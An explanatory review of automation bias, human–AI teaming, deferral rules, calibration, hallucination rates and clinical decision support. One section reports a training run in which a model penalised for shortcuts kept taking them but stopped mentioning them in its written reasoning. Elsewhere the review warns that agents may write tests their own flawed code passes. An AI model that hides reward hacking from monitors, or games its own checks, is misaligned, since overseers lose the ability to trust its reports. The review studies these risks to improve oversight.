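*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, too few to safely conclude that experts are immune to automation bias, especially since the mammography experts were not.

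Doctors who use language models face a similar problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six. Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points for reasoning overall and 18 points for the leading diagnosis alone.

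Half of the second group's advice was sound, so the damage on the three faulty cases was presumably greater than the average suggests. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using language models, which included evaluating their output critically. The course evidently didn't prevent the problem, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. No group worked without AI either, so the trial also can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the no-advice baseline.

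Doctors can also underuse a good system. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model scored higher on its own.

### Are two better than one?

If people could reliably tell when the AI was wrong, a person with an AI should do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two average scores in standard deviations; 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07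 to 0.39).

The outcome depended mainly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination trailed it by 0.54. An earlier experiment shows this contrast in two tasks on which the AI was 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. So for every 100 hotel reviews, participants replaced four more correct AI answers with wrong ones than they corrected, while for every 100 birds, they corrected 17 more AI errors than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it, which fits the mammography results.

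Participants would have done better on the hotel reviews by accepting every AI answer, which would have made their over-reliance rate 100%. A high rate therefore does not always indicate bad judgement, because people who cannot tell which outputs are wrong do best by following the more accurate source. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, cite an argument that in many experiments even a perfectly rational person could not have identified the correct answer from the information provided. Over-reliance in such a study reflects missing evidence, so urging people to be more careful would not help.

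The 2024 analysis covered few generative systems. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, restricted to generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data. The analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The agents may have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses show the same pattern in almost entirely separate sets of studies, gathered by different methods. If the combination falls short because the AI is better than the person, the gap could widen as models overtake people at more tasks.

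Both analyses compare average scores, so neither shows that an organisation should remove a reviewer who catches the few errors that would do serious harm.

### Errors that users never mention

Companies that run chatbots often look for errors in complaints and corrections. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (March 2026), Potts and Sudhof estimated how many failures this misses. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. They called a failure *invisible* if the user gave no overt sign of it. Something had gone wrong in 63% of the conversations. Of these, 79% had only invisible failures, 12% had only visible ones, and 9% had both.

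Users may have noticed some of the invisible failures. In the most common pattern, the "walkaway", the user stopped replying, and some of those users may have left because they saw that the answer was bad. Of all the conversations, 63% contained only one message from the user. In conversations with more than one, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%, which is probably the fairer figure for people who had a chance to object. Two other patterns look more like errors that the user missed. In the "confidence trap", the AI states something false with certainty and the user accepts it, and in the "silent mismatch", it gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask.

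The failure labels are also less certain than they look. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude on 94% of them (a kappa of 0.84) when both models worked from the same short summary of signals in each conversation, but kappa fell to 0.62 when they labelled the full conversations.

Potts and Sudhof tested whether their results held for newer models by giving 2,000 of the single-message requests to four of them. The share of conversations with a failure fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is real progress. The great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the method almost guarantees this, because the original users could not have objected to answers they never saw.

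Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see it break. In fields where users rarely complain, a company cannot assume that the AI's answers are good.

### Testing the remedies

**Explanations.** Reviewers need time to read an explanation with each output, and it isn't independent evidence because it comes from the system they are checking. It helps if it points to something they can check, such as a feature on a scan. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found, in an experiment with written radiology cases, that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped doctors find and correct the model's errors. But *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect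 of its biased answers on them.

Nguyen and colleagues tried a more active explanation, in which participants chose which parts of the photograph the program should use and saw whether its answer changed. The over-reliance rate stayed at about 40%. When the program kept its wrong answer after the participant's changes, people accepted that answer 47% of the time, compared with 35% when it switched to the correct one. They seem to have taken the unchanged answer as a sign that it was right.

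The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations. The 2026 meta-analysis links them to a larger advantage over people working alone, but people can gain that advantage by following a good AI more often, without catching any more of its errors. Berger and colleagues suggest that the effect of explanations may depend on feedback, which could help explain the mixed results. Of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, they found only ten that included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people had both explanations and this feedback, the combination of person and AI tended to outperform the better of the two alone (by 0.30, though the interval includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, it fell short of the better of the two by 0.31. No study had varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may account for some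 of this. Feedback also takes time, because someone has to establish the right answer, and in work like Deloitte's that may never happen.

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's form an independent judgement, and any disagreement gives them a reason to look again. That independence is valuable. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than either alone, because the two made different errors. But answering first protects people only partly once they see the AI's answer. In the blood-disease study, doctors answered before seeing the model's response, and when that response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse.

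Answering first takes more time than any other remedy here, since the person does the whole job before the AI contributes. Under-reliance is also likely to rise if people defend what they have already written. On the hotel reviews, people would have scored 55% by always keeping their own answer and 73% by always accepting the AI's. Answering first therefore suits rare, serious decisions by people who are good at the task.

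**Highlighted uncertainty.** A warning repeated on every output may just make people rely on the AI too little, but a signal specific to each case can help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

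A doctor can read a traffic light in a moment, so the benefit is well worth the time. However, the trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, and its overall score does not separate the two reliance rates. A green light on a wrong answer could make over-reliance worse. The benefit also depends on the source of the rating. In the 2024 meta-analysis, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

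Source links make checking faster, which matters if people defer most when checking is hard. Even so, at two minutes each, opening 100 references takes a little over three hours. A link that nobody opens can make over-reliance worse, because the text looks better supported. Potts and Sudhof observed that false answers in the "confidence trap" very often cited real-sounding sources. Links therefore work best when someone is assigned to open them and each one leads to the exact passage, so the reader can see whether it supports the claim.

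**Automated checks.** A program can look up every reference in a catalogue within seconds, without lapses in attention. It would probably have flagged Deloitte's invented references, but it couldn't determine whether a genuine source supports the claim attached to it. Lovable's access check needed only two tests, one to confirm that a permitted user could log in and open the page, and one to confirm that a stranger couldn't open it. Someone has to write those tests from the intended rule, because an agent that has misinterpreted the rule may write tests that its own faulty code passes.

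Automated checks reduce the number of errors that reach the reviewer, and each run takes almost none of the reviewer's time. But if people treat "all tests passed" as proof that the whole output is right, they can rely too much on the parts the checks don't cover. If the checks raise many false alarms, people will waste time on correct outputs and may learn to ignore the alarms.

**A second model.** Another model can also choose which outputs a person should look at. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, worked out the best rule for sending outputs to an expensive reviewer. Let $\eta(z)$ be the probability that the reviewer would change output *z*, and $c(z)$ the cost of reviewing it. The reviewer should see the output when

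$$\eta(z) > \alpha + \beta c(z)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how likely a correction must be in general and $\beta$ raises the bar for outputs that take longer to check. Their algorithm estimates the probability from past reviews. On four sets of test questions, it missed fewer needed corrections than a language model asked to pick the outputs directly.

The attentive reviewer in the earlier example misses 40% of errors. Checking 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong, takes this reviewer 500 hours at three minutes each and leaves 325 failures. Suppose instead that a second model flags 1,000 outputs, including 350 of the wrong ones, and the reviewer checks only those. The 150 unflagged errors go through, along with 140 that the reviewer misses and 21 that they notice but fail to repair. The reviewer also wrongly overrides about seven correct outputs, which brings the total to 318 failures after 50 hours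 of work. They find an error in about one in five of the outputs they check, which should help keep them alert.

The saving disappears if people trust the flag too much. If a reviewer wrongly overrides 10% of the correct outputs that the model flags, instead of 1%, the total rises to 376 failures. The calculation also assumes that the second model catches 70% of the errors, and it may catch far fewer if it shares the first one's blind spots. The flagged outputs alone wouldn't reveal this, so the organisation also needs to check a random sample of the rest. In this example, one unflagged output in 60 is wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain about five errors.

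## How an AI can signal doubt, ask or hold back

An AI may have some evidence about whether its own output is right. If that evidence is good, the AI can hold back before making an error that someone would have to catch. It can also display its confidence and let the person decide. Displaying confidence helped in the traffic-light trial but made no significant difference across experiments in general.

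When the clinic's agent is unsure about a booking, it can respond in four ways. *Abstention* means declining to answer or act, so the agent leaves the appointment unchanged and says so. *Deferral* means passing the case to a person, perhaps a nurse who reads the referral letter and picks the slot. With a *clarifying question*, the agent asks for one missing fact and then carries on: "The rota has the doctor away on the 21st. Did you mean the 21st instead of the 14th?" With *reduced service*, it does only the part it is sure of, such as listing three possible slots without booking any.

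The best response depends on who has the missing information. Only the receptionist knows which day they meant, so the agent should ask them. A nurse can judge a vaguely worded letter, so the agent should defer to the nurse. If the second page of the letter never arrived, neither the receptionist nor the nurse can help, and the agent should wait for the page. Abstaining can also cause harm, because if the agent skips a patient and nobody reads its note, that patient will still travel to see a doctor who isn't there.

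### When to pass a case on

Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right about a case, *C* the cost of an error, *q* the cost of asking a person, and *h* the chance that the person gets the case wrong. If the AI goes ahead, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it asks, the expected cost is *q* + *hC*, because the person may also make an error. The AI should therefore defer when

$$(1-p)C > q + hC, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < 1 - h - \frac{q}{C}$$

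Suppose asking a person takes two minutes of their time and an error takes 60 minutes to fix. If the person is never wrong, the AI should ask whenever it is less than 96.7% likely to be right. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold falls to 86.7%. An AI that is 90% likely to be right should therefore ask only if the person is never wrong. Acting without asking loses an expected six minutes, while asking loses two if the person is never wrong and an expected eight if they are wrong 10% of the time.

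The rule assumes that an error does the same harm whoever makes it and that nobody catches it later. The value of *h* should be the person's error rate on the cases the AI passes on. Their average error rate is usually too low, because the AI passes on the cases it finds hard, and vague letters and blurred images are hard for people too. If the person gets 30% of those cases wrong, the threshold drops to 0.667, and many cases that seemed worth passing on no longer are.

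When *h* is zero, the AI should hold back if *p* is below 1 − *q*/*C*. This is *Chow's reject rule*, which C. K. Chow worked out for machines that read printed characters. A higher threshold reduces errors among the answers the AI gives but leaves more cases for people. As long as *p* is correct, no other way of choosing which cases to reject leaves fewer errors for the same number of rejections.

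*Learning to defer*, which David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed in 2018, accounts for the person's mistakes, whereas Chow's rule treats the person as a perfect fallback. Developers train a model on past cases for which they have both the right answer and the person's answer. The model can answer each case or pass it to the person. Training penalises the model for its own errors when it answers and for the person's errors when it passes. The model therefore learns to pass the cases where the person does better, which are not always the hardest ones for the model.

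Suppose an AI reads 100 chest scans and 100 bone scans, and gets 90 of the chest scans and 80 of the bone scans right. A radiologist would get 97 and 70 right. The AI alone makes 30 errors. If it hands the bone scans to the radiologist because it is less sure of them, the total rises to 40. If it hands over the chest scans instead, the total falls to 23.

Few workplaces have the records this method needs, because someone must establish the right answer for every case used in training. The records also go out of date, so a model trained on one radiologist's errors may pass the wrong cases to their replacement. And if the radiologist never sees another bone scan, their skill at reading them will fade, as Bainbridge's argument implies, and nobody will be collecting evidence of the decline.

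### When the confidence is wrong

All these rules depend on *p*. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Developers check this by grouping past answers by confidence and counting how many in each group were right.

Suppose a model reports 97% confidence on cases where it is right 85% of the time, and the person it could ask is never wrong. With the figures above, the model goes ahead and loses an average of nine minutes per case, when asking would have taken two. An underconfident model, which reports 90% but is right 98% of the time, will spend two minutes asking to avoid an expected loss of 1.2 minutes.

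Confidence scores have to be calibrated and also separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help people choose which answers to check.

Good calibration on average can hide a group of cases where the model does badly. Suppose the clinic's agent reports 95% confidence on each of 1,000 referral letters. It reads 98% of the 900 typed letters correctly, but only 68% of the 100 handwritten ones. That makes 950 correct readings, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated, although it should have been passing the handwritten letters to a nurse. If new GPs join and half the letters are now handwritten, the same model will still report 95% confidence but be right only 83% of the time.

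To catch this, the clinic has to check calibration separately for each kind of letter, using a random sample that includes letters the agent was sure about. The agent has reason to hold back on an unfamiliar kind of input, whatever its confidence score, because the calibration data contain nothing like it.

### A robot that asks for help

*A Human-in-the-Loop Confidence-Aware Failure Recovery Framework for Modular Robot Policies* (Banerjee, Palempalli and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of this kind on a robot arm that picks up food for people who need help eating. The robot's software has four modules: the first names a food on the plate, the second finds it in the camera image, the third chooses whether to skewer, scoop or twirl it, and the fourth works out where the fork should go. All four must be right for the robot to pick up a bite, so it has to decide which module to ask about as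 well as whether to ask. Naming the food won't help if the fork is in the wrong place.

The program picks a module by weighing the effort of answering a question against the chance that the module is wrong. It then asks if

$$c_{\text{expert}} - c_i > \lambda q_i$$

where $c_{\text{expert}}$ is the confidence it places in the person's answer, $c_i$ is its confidence in the module, $q_i$ is the effort of answering, and $\lambda$ sets how much that effort counts. This is the deferral rule in different symbols, with 1 − *h* as $c_{\text{expert}}$, *p* as $c_i$ and 1/*C* as $\lambda$. The effort estimates come from a model that Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, built from an online study with 106 people, 14 of whom had mobility limitations.

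The modules' raw confidence scores were unreliable, so the team collected 66 to 96 examples per module and used them to convert each score to 0 or 1. Roughly, a score became 1 only if it was typical of the module's first choices and not of its second choices, so an unusually high score also counted as doubt.

In the first study, ten people wore resistance bands that restricted their movement. The robot tried to pick up five items from each plate, with up to three attempts at each. Participants found this robot significantly less demanding than one that asked about all four modules, and rated it significantly more successful than one that never asked. Both are easy baselines to beat because each is extreme in how much it asks.

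In a second, harder study with ten more people, the team made the food-naming module faulty, so that nine times out of ten it gave a random label with a confidence of 0.65. The competing robot used the same rule for when to ask, but always asked about the module with the lowest confidence. The robot that also weighed effort did significantly better on task performance, workload and satisfaction. The team's simulations suggest this is because the least confident module may be working properly and require a demanding question, when an easy question would be enough for a more confident module that has failed.

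Two people who need help with eating, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury, then tried the robot at home. Both were more satisfied with it than with the robots that always or never asked. One said that a few extra questions on a tablet took little effort, though they still rated constant asking as more work. The other was frustrated by the time the robot spent on failed attempts. Asking less can therefore also increase a person's workload if it leads to more failures. The sessions were short, with 22 people in all, so they don't show how people would feel about the questions after months of meals.

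The team also simulated people who give wrong answers, and every method did worse as the answers became less reliable. A version that kept asking until its confidence passed a fixed threshold asked too many questions, because unreliable answers never raised its confidence enough. The version that weighed effort asked too few, because an unreliable answer was rarely worth the effort.

### How often models guess

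Chatbots face the same choice when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures what they do with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines a "hallucination rate":

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

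Among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, the rate measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. This is much higher than the share of all its answers that are wrong. The rate also can't distinguish a guess from a false belief.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the November figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm published figures for the other three models in October. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

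| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The settings may explain some of the differences. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4%, so the same model guesses more often when it reasons for longer. A model also doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest at 8%.

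Companies also use "hallucination rate" for different measures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. Neither figure is comparable with the 59%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on this test, but it also guesses a lot. At maximum effort, it answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) is 67. It therefore gets about 12% wrong and declines or partly answers the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, is somewhat over half.

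Imagine a more cautious model that knows only 55% of the answers but has a hallucination rate of 4%. Out of 100 questions, it gets about 2 wrong and leaves 43 for the user to look up, at two minutes each. If a wrong answer costs an hour, the cautious model costs the user about 3.2 hours per 100 questions and Claude Fable 5.2 about 12.3. Fable becomes the better choice only when a wrong answer costs less than about seven minutes. (This counts partial answers as declined and assumes that the user always looks things up correctly.)

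How developers score models affects how often the models guess. If a test counts only correct answers, declining scores no better than being wrong, so a model should always guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that such scoring has encouraged models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question. Under the net score, a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Under the deferral rule, a 50% threshold means treating an error as only twice as bad as asking. If an error is 30 times as bad, as in the example with an hour and two minutes, the model should answer only when it is more than 97% likely to be right.

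The overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October weights accuracy on this test at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%, so a developer trying to raise a model's ranking still has more to gain from correct answers than from caution.

### Whether models admit their errors

A model can hold back only if something in it registers doubt, and a person can act on that doubt only if the model reports it. Training can stop a model from reporting doubt that it still registers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this seems to have happened. Google had penalised a model for taking shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task as intended. The penalty was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes while working towards an answer as well.

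The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google gives these results as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This was a single training run, and it concerned shortcuts rather than ordinary factual errors, so it doesn't show how often models in everyday use hide their mistakes. But it does show that fewer admissions can mean worse reporting rather than better behaviour. A designer can have the system stop and check when a model admits a shortcut, but should still check its work when it admits nothing. For example, if an agent reports that all tests passed, a separate program can run them again.

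### Refusing without a confidence score

A system can also refuse without using a confidence score. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) calls this *structural abstention*, in which the system has no way to express a request it can't answer, and distinguishes it from *statistical abstention*, in which the system estimates whether to trust an answer.

Wu gives the example of a sales manager who wants to know which store sold the most of a product last week. Usually, a language model turns the question into a database query. If it chooses the wrong table, the manager gets a plausible but wrong answer and can't read the query that produced it. In Wu's design, the model can influence which question the system answers, but never the figure the system returns.

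1. The model helps to work out what the manager wants and asks for anything missing, such as the city or the date.
2. An ordinary program matches the request to a fixed collection of question templates, which people who know the database have written.
3. The system restates the matched question in plain words and waits for the manager to confirm it.
4. An ordinary program turns the confirmed question into a query, and the database does the arithmetic.
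5. The system puts the result into a sentence.

If no template fits, the system offers the nearest questions it can answer. It can also detect some questions that have no single right answer. For example, the manager might ask for total sales at "premium" and "standard" stores when some stores belong to both groups. Adding the two figures would count those stores twice. A language model might well write a query that double-counts them without warning, whereas Wu's system asks the manager to choose one group at a time.

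Wu led the development of such a system at Apple, where it ran for about two years with a few thousand templates. The paper gives no accuracy figures, and the team never counted how often the system answered, asked or refused. Wu acknowledges that nobody has directly tested the central claim, that visible refusals are better than fluent errors. Researchers could test it by giving people the same questions on both kinds of system and counting how many errors they notice.

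Apple's team eventually began moving to an agent that writes its own queries with the help of lookup tools. The database still does the arithmetic, so the model doesn't make up the figure, and people can inspect the record of the agent's steps. But the agent can again choose the wrong table and return a convincing wrong answer. The team gave up some of the original protection so the system could answer more questions.

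Wu recommends the stricter design only where users can't check the query, the same kinds of question keep coming up, and an error does much more harm than a refusal. An analyst investigating an anomaly in data they know well would find that this design gets in the way, because most of their questions are new and they can read the queries themselves.

Wu suggests extending the idea to agents, so that a model could propose an action and, after an approval point, an ordinary program would decide what to execute. The team has not built this version. It would prevent the model from improvising an unsupported action, but human mistakes could still get through. If someone writes a template that uses the wrong table, everyone who asks that question gets the same wrong figure. Or if the manager confirms a question about the wrong week without reading it, the system will answer for that week.

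## When the person is wrong

People who work with AI systems type wrong dates, believe things that aren't true, give bad orders and reject output that was right. An AI that simply follows instructions passes these errors on. To stop an error, an AI needs evidence that the person is wrong and the authority to act. A more forceful response requires stronger evidence and more authority.

### Four errors and five responses

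A *slip in what someone enters* is the easiest mistake to deal with. The clinic's receptionist who types the 14th instead of the 21st knows the right date, and will agree as soon as the agent points out that the doctor is working on the 14th. Someone with a *false belief* has entered what they meant to, so they will answer yes if the system asks "Are you sure?" The system has to show them a fact they haven't seen.

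An *unwise instruction* can rest on correct facts. If the receptionist tells the agent to cancel every patient who hasn't confirmed by noon, they may already know that some people don't read their texts. The agent can list who would lose an appointment, but the clinic has to decide whether that matters more than avoiding empty slots. In a *wrong override*, the person rejects an AI answer that was right. Repeating the answer won't settle the disagreement, so the AI has to point to other evidence, such as a line in the referral letter.

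The system can respond to each of these errors in five ways, starting with the mildest.

| | Slip: types the 14th instead of the 21st | False belief: thinks a patient has already had a scan | Unwise instruction: cancel everyone who hasn't confirmed by noon | Wrong override: moves a wound check from two weeks to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Did you mean the 21st?" | "When did the scan take place?" | "Does this include patients without a mobile phone?" | "Has the surgeon agreed to six weeks?" |
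| Warn | Points out that the doctor is working on the 14th | Points out that the file holds no scan result | Lists the urgent patients who would lose their slots | Shows the line in the letter that gives two weeks |
| Require confirmation | Has them type the date again | Has them enter the date of the scan | Has them approve each urgent cancellation by name | Has them give a reason |
| Refuse | Leaves the 14th alone | Won't cancel the scan booking | Cancels nobody until a manager agrees | Won't save the change until a nurse agrees |
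| Override | Clears the 21st instead | Rebooks the scan after they cancel it | Keeps the bookings and sends reminders | Moves the check back to two weeks |

Horvitz's threshold for acting on a guess, *C*/(*B* + *C*), roughly estimates how likely an error must be to justify each response. *B* is the harm the response prevents when the person is wrong, and *C* is the harm it does when they are right. Suppose the receptionist's error would take an hour to fix. A question takes ten seconds to answer, so the agent should ask if the chance of an error is above about 0.3%. A refusal that sends the receptionist off to find a nurse for 15 minutes needs a 20% chance. A wrong override does an hour's damage, which puts the threshold at 50%. If nobody notices the override and the damage grows to nine hours, the threshold rises to 90%. The calculation assumes that every response works when the person is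 wrong, so it sets the threshold too low for questions and warnings, which people can click through.

The stronger responses also need authority. To ask or warn, the agent only needs access to the rota and the letters. Confirmations take staff time, so a manager should decide where they are worth the time. A refusal needs a rule set beforehand by somebody responsible for patients, and the receptionist needs a person who can lift it, which makes a refusal a kind of deferral. An override replaces the person's decision with the machine's, which is hard to justify unless there is no time to ask, the organisation has accepted responsibility for the result, and the people concerned know that the system can do it. The clinic does not need overrides because nothing there happens that fast.

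People can also err by leaving something out. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeats a standard distinction between errors of *commission*, which are wrong or unnecessary actions, and errors of *omission*, which are failures to do something required. An omission leaves nothing on the screen that looks wrong, so a system can catch it only by checking for what should be there.

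### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a system that checks for both kinds of error. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription. The model returns a colour. Green puts a tick on the screen, yellow shows a bell that the clinician can ignore, and red opens a pop-up that they must acknowledge before going on. They can do so without changing anything, so the tool never refuses or overrides a decision.

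From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the others, recording the alerts they would have seen. The study covered 106 clinicians and 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table compares the two groups after the first month.

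| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits for each error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The doctors rated the clinicians' notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may come from fuller notes rather than better care. This is most likely for history-taking, where errors fell most. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

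The effect on patients is less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of almost the same tool, run between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but not significantly. The team concludes that any benefit is probably modest.

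An average like this can hide the few times the tool helps catch something important. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find a heart defect in an infant. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One such child among thousands of patients with coughs and fevers would barely change the trial's result, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

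### Getting the alerts right

Clinicians had to press a button to use the first version of Penda's tool, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. For the new version, the team first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so the team changed the check to run whenever the clinician leaves a field.

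The team set the thresholds mainly by giving the model examples of what deserves each colour. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because a diagnosis depends on them. Missing details in the history did too at first, but this caused so many pop-ups that the team relaxed the rule. It added yellow for problems that deserved attention but not an interruption, and the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming. It also fixed a fault where acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of unfinished notes, which produced another red alert. When the rollout slowed the system down, engineers reworked it to answer in under three seconds on average.

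At the start of the rollout, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then sent colleagues to coach the clinicians who could see them, and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% of their visits, while in the other group it stayed at 40%. The share of their visits that started with a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning from the tool, or at least learning how to write notes that didn't set off red alerts. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts showed no lasting improvement.

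The colours did indicate how likely a treatment error was. The doctors judged that there were treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended on red for treatment, 54% of those that ended on yellow and still 34% of those that ended on green. For ordering tests, error rates did not differ significantly by colour.

Clinicians also have to see an alert before they can act on it. Early in the rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because at that stage the pop-ups did not appear reliably and the system did not record acknowledgements.

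### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing too many that don't matter. Electronic prescribing is the classic example. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because overriding an alert is sometimes the right decision. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that American clinicians overrode about half of their alerts, and that about half of the overrides examined were appropriate.

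A more sensitive alert can prevent fewer errors if its false alarms lead prescribers to ignore it. If 200 of 10,000 prescriptions contain a serious error, an alert that catches 90% of the errors and goes off on 10% of the sound prescriptions will produce 180 true alarms and 980 false ones. If prescribers come to act on only a fifth of the true alarms, the alert prevents 36 errors. A stricter alert that catches 70% of the errors and goes off on 1% of the sound prescriptions will produce 140 true alarms and 98 false ones. If prescribers act on four fifths of those true alarms, it prevents 112 errors. The response rates are invented, but the example shows why the number of errors a system flags is a poor measure of how many it prevents.

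Reducing false alarms doesn't prevent all wrong overrides. In the randomised trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The panel judged from the records and had not met the patients, so some clinicians may have had good reasons they didn't write down. Even so, wrong overrides of mostly good advice seem to have been common.

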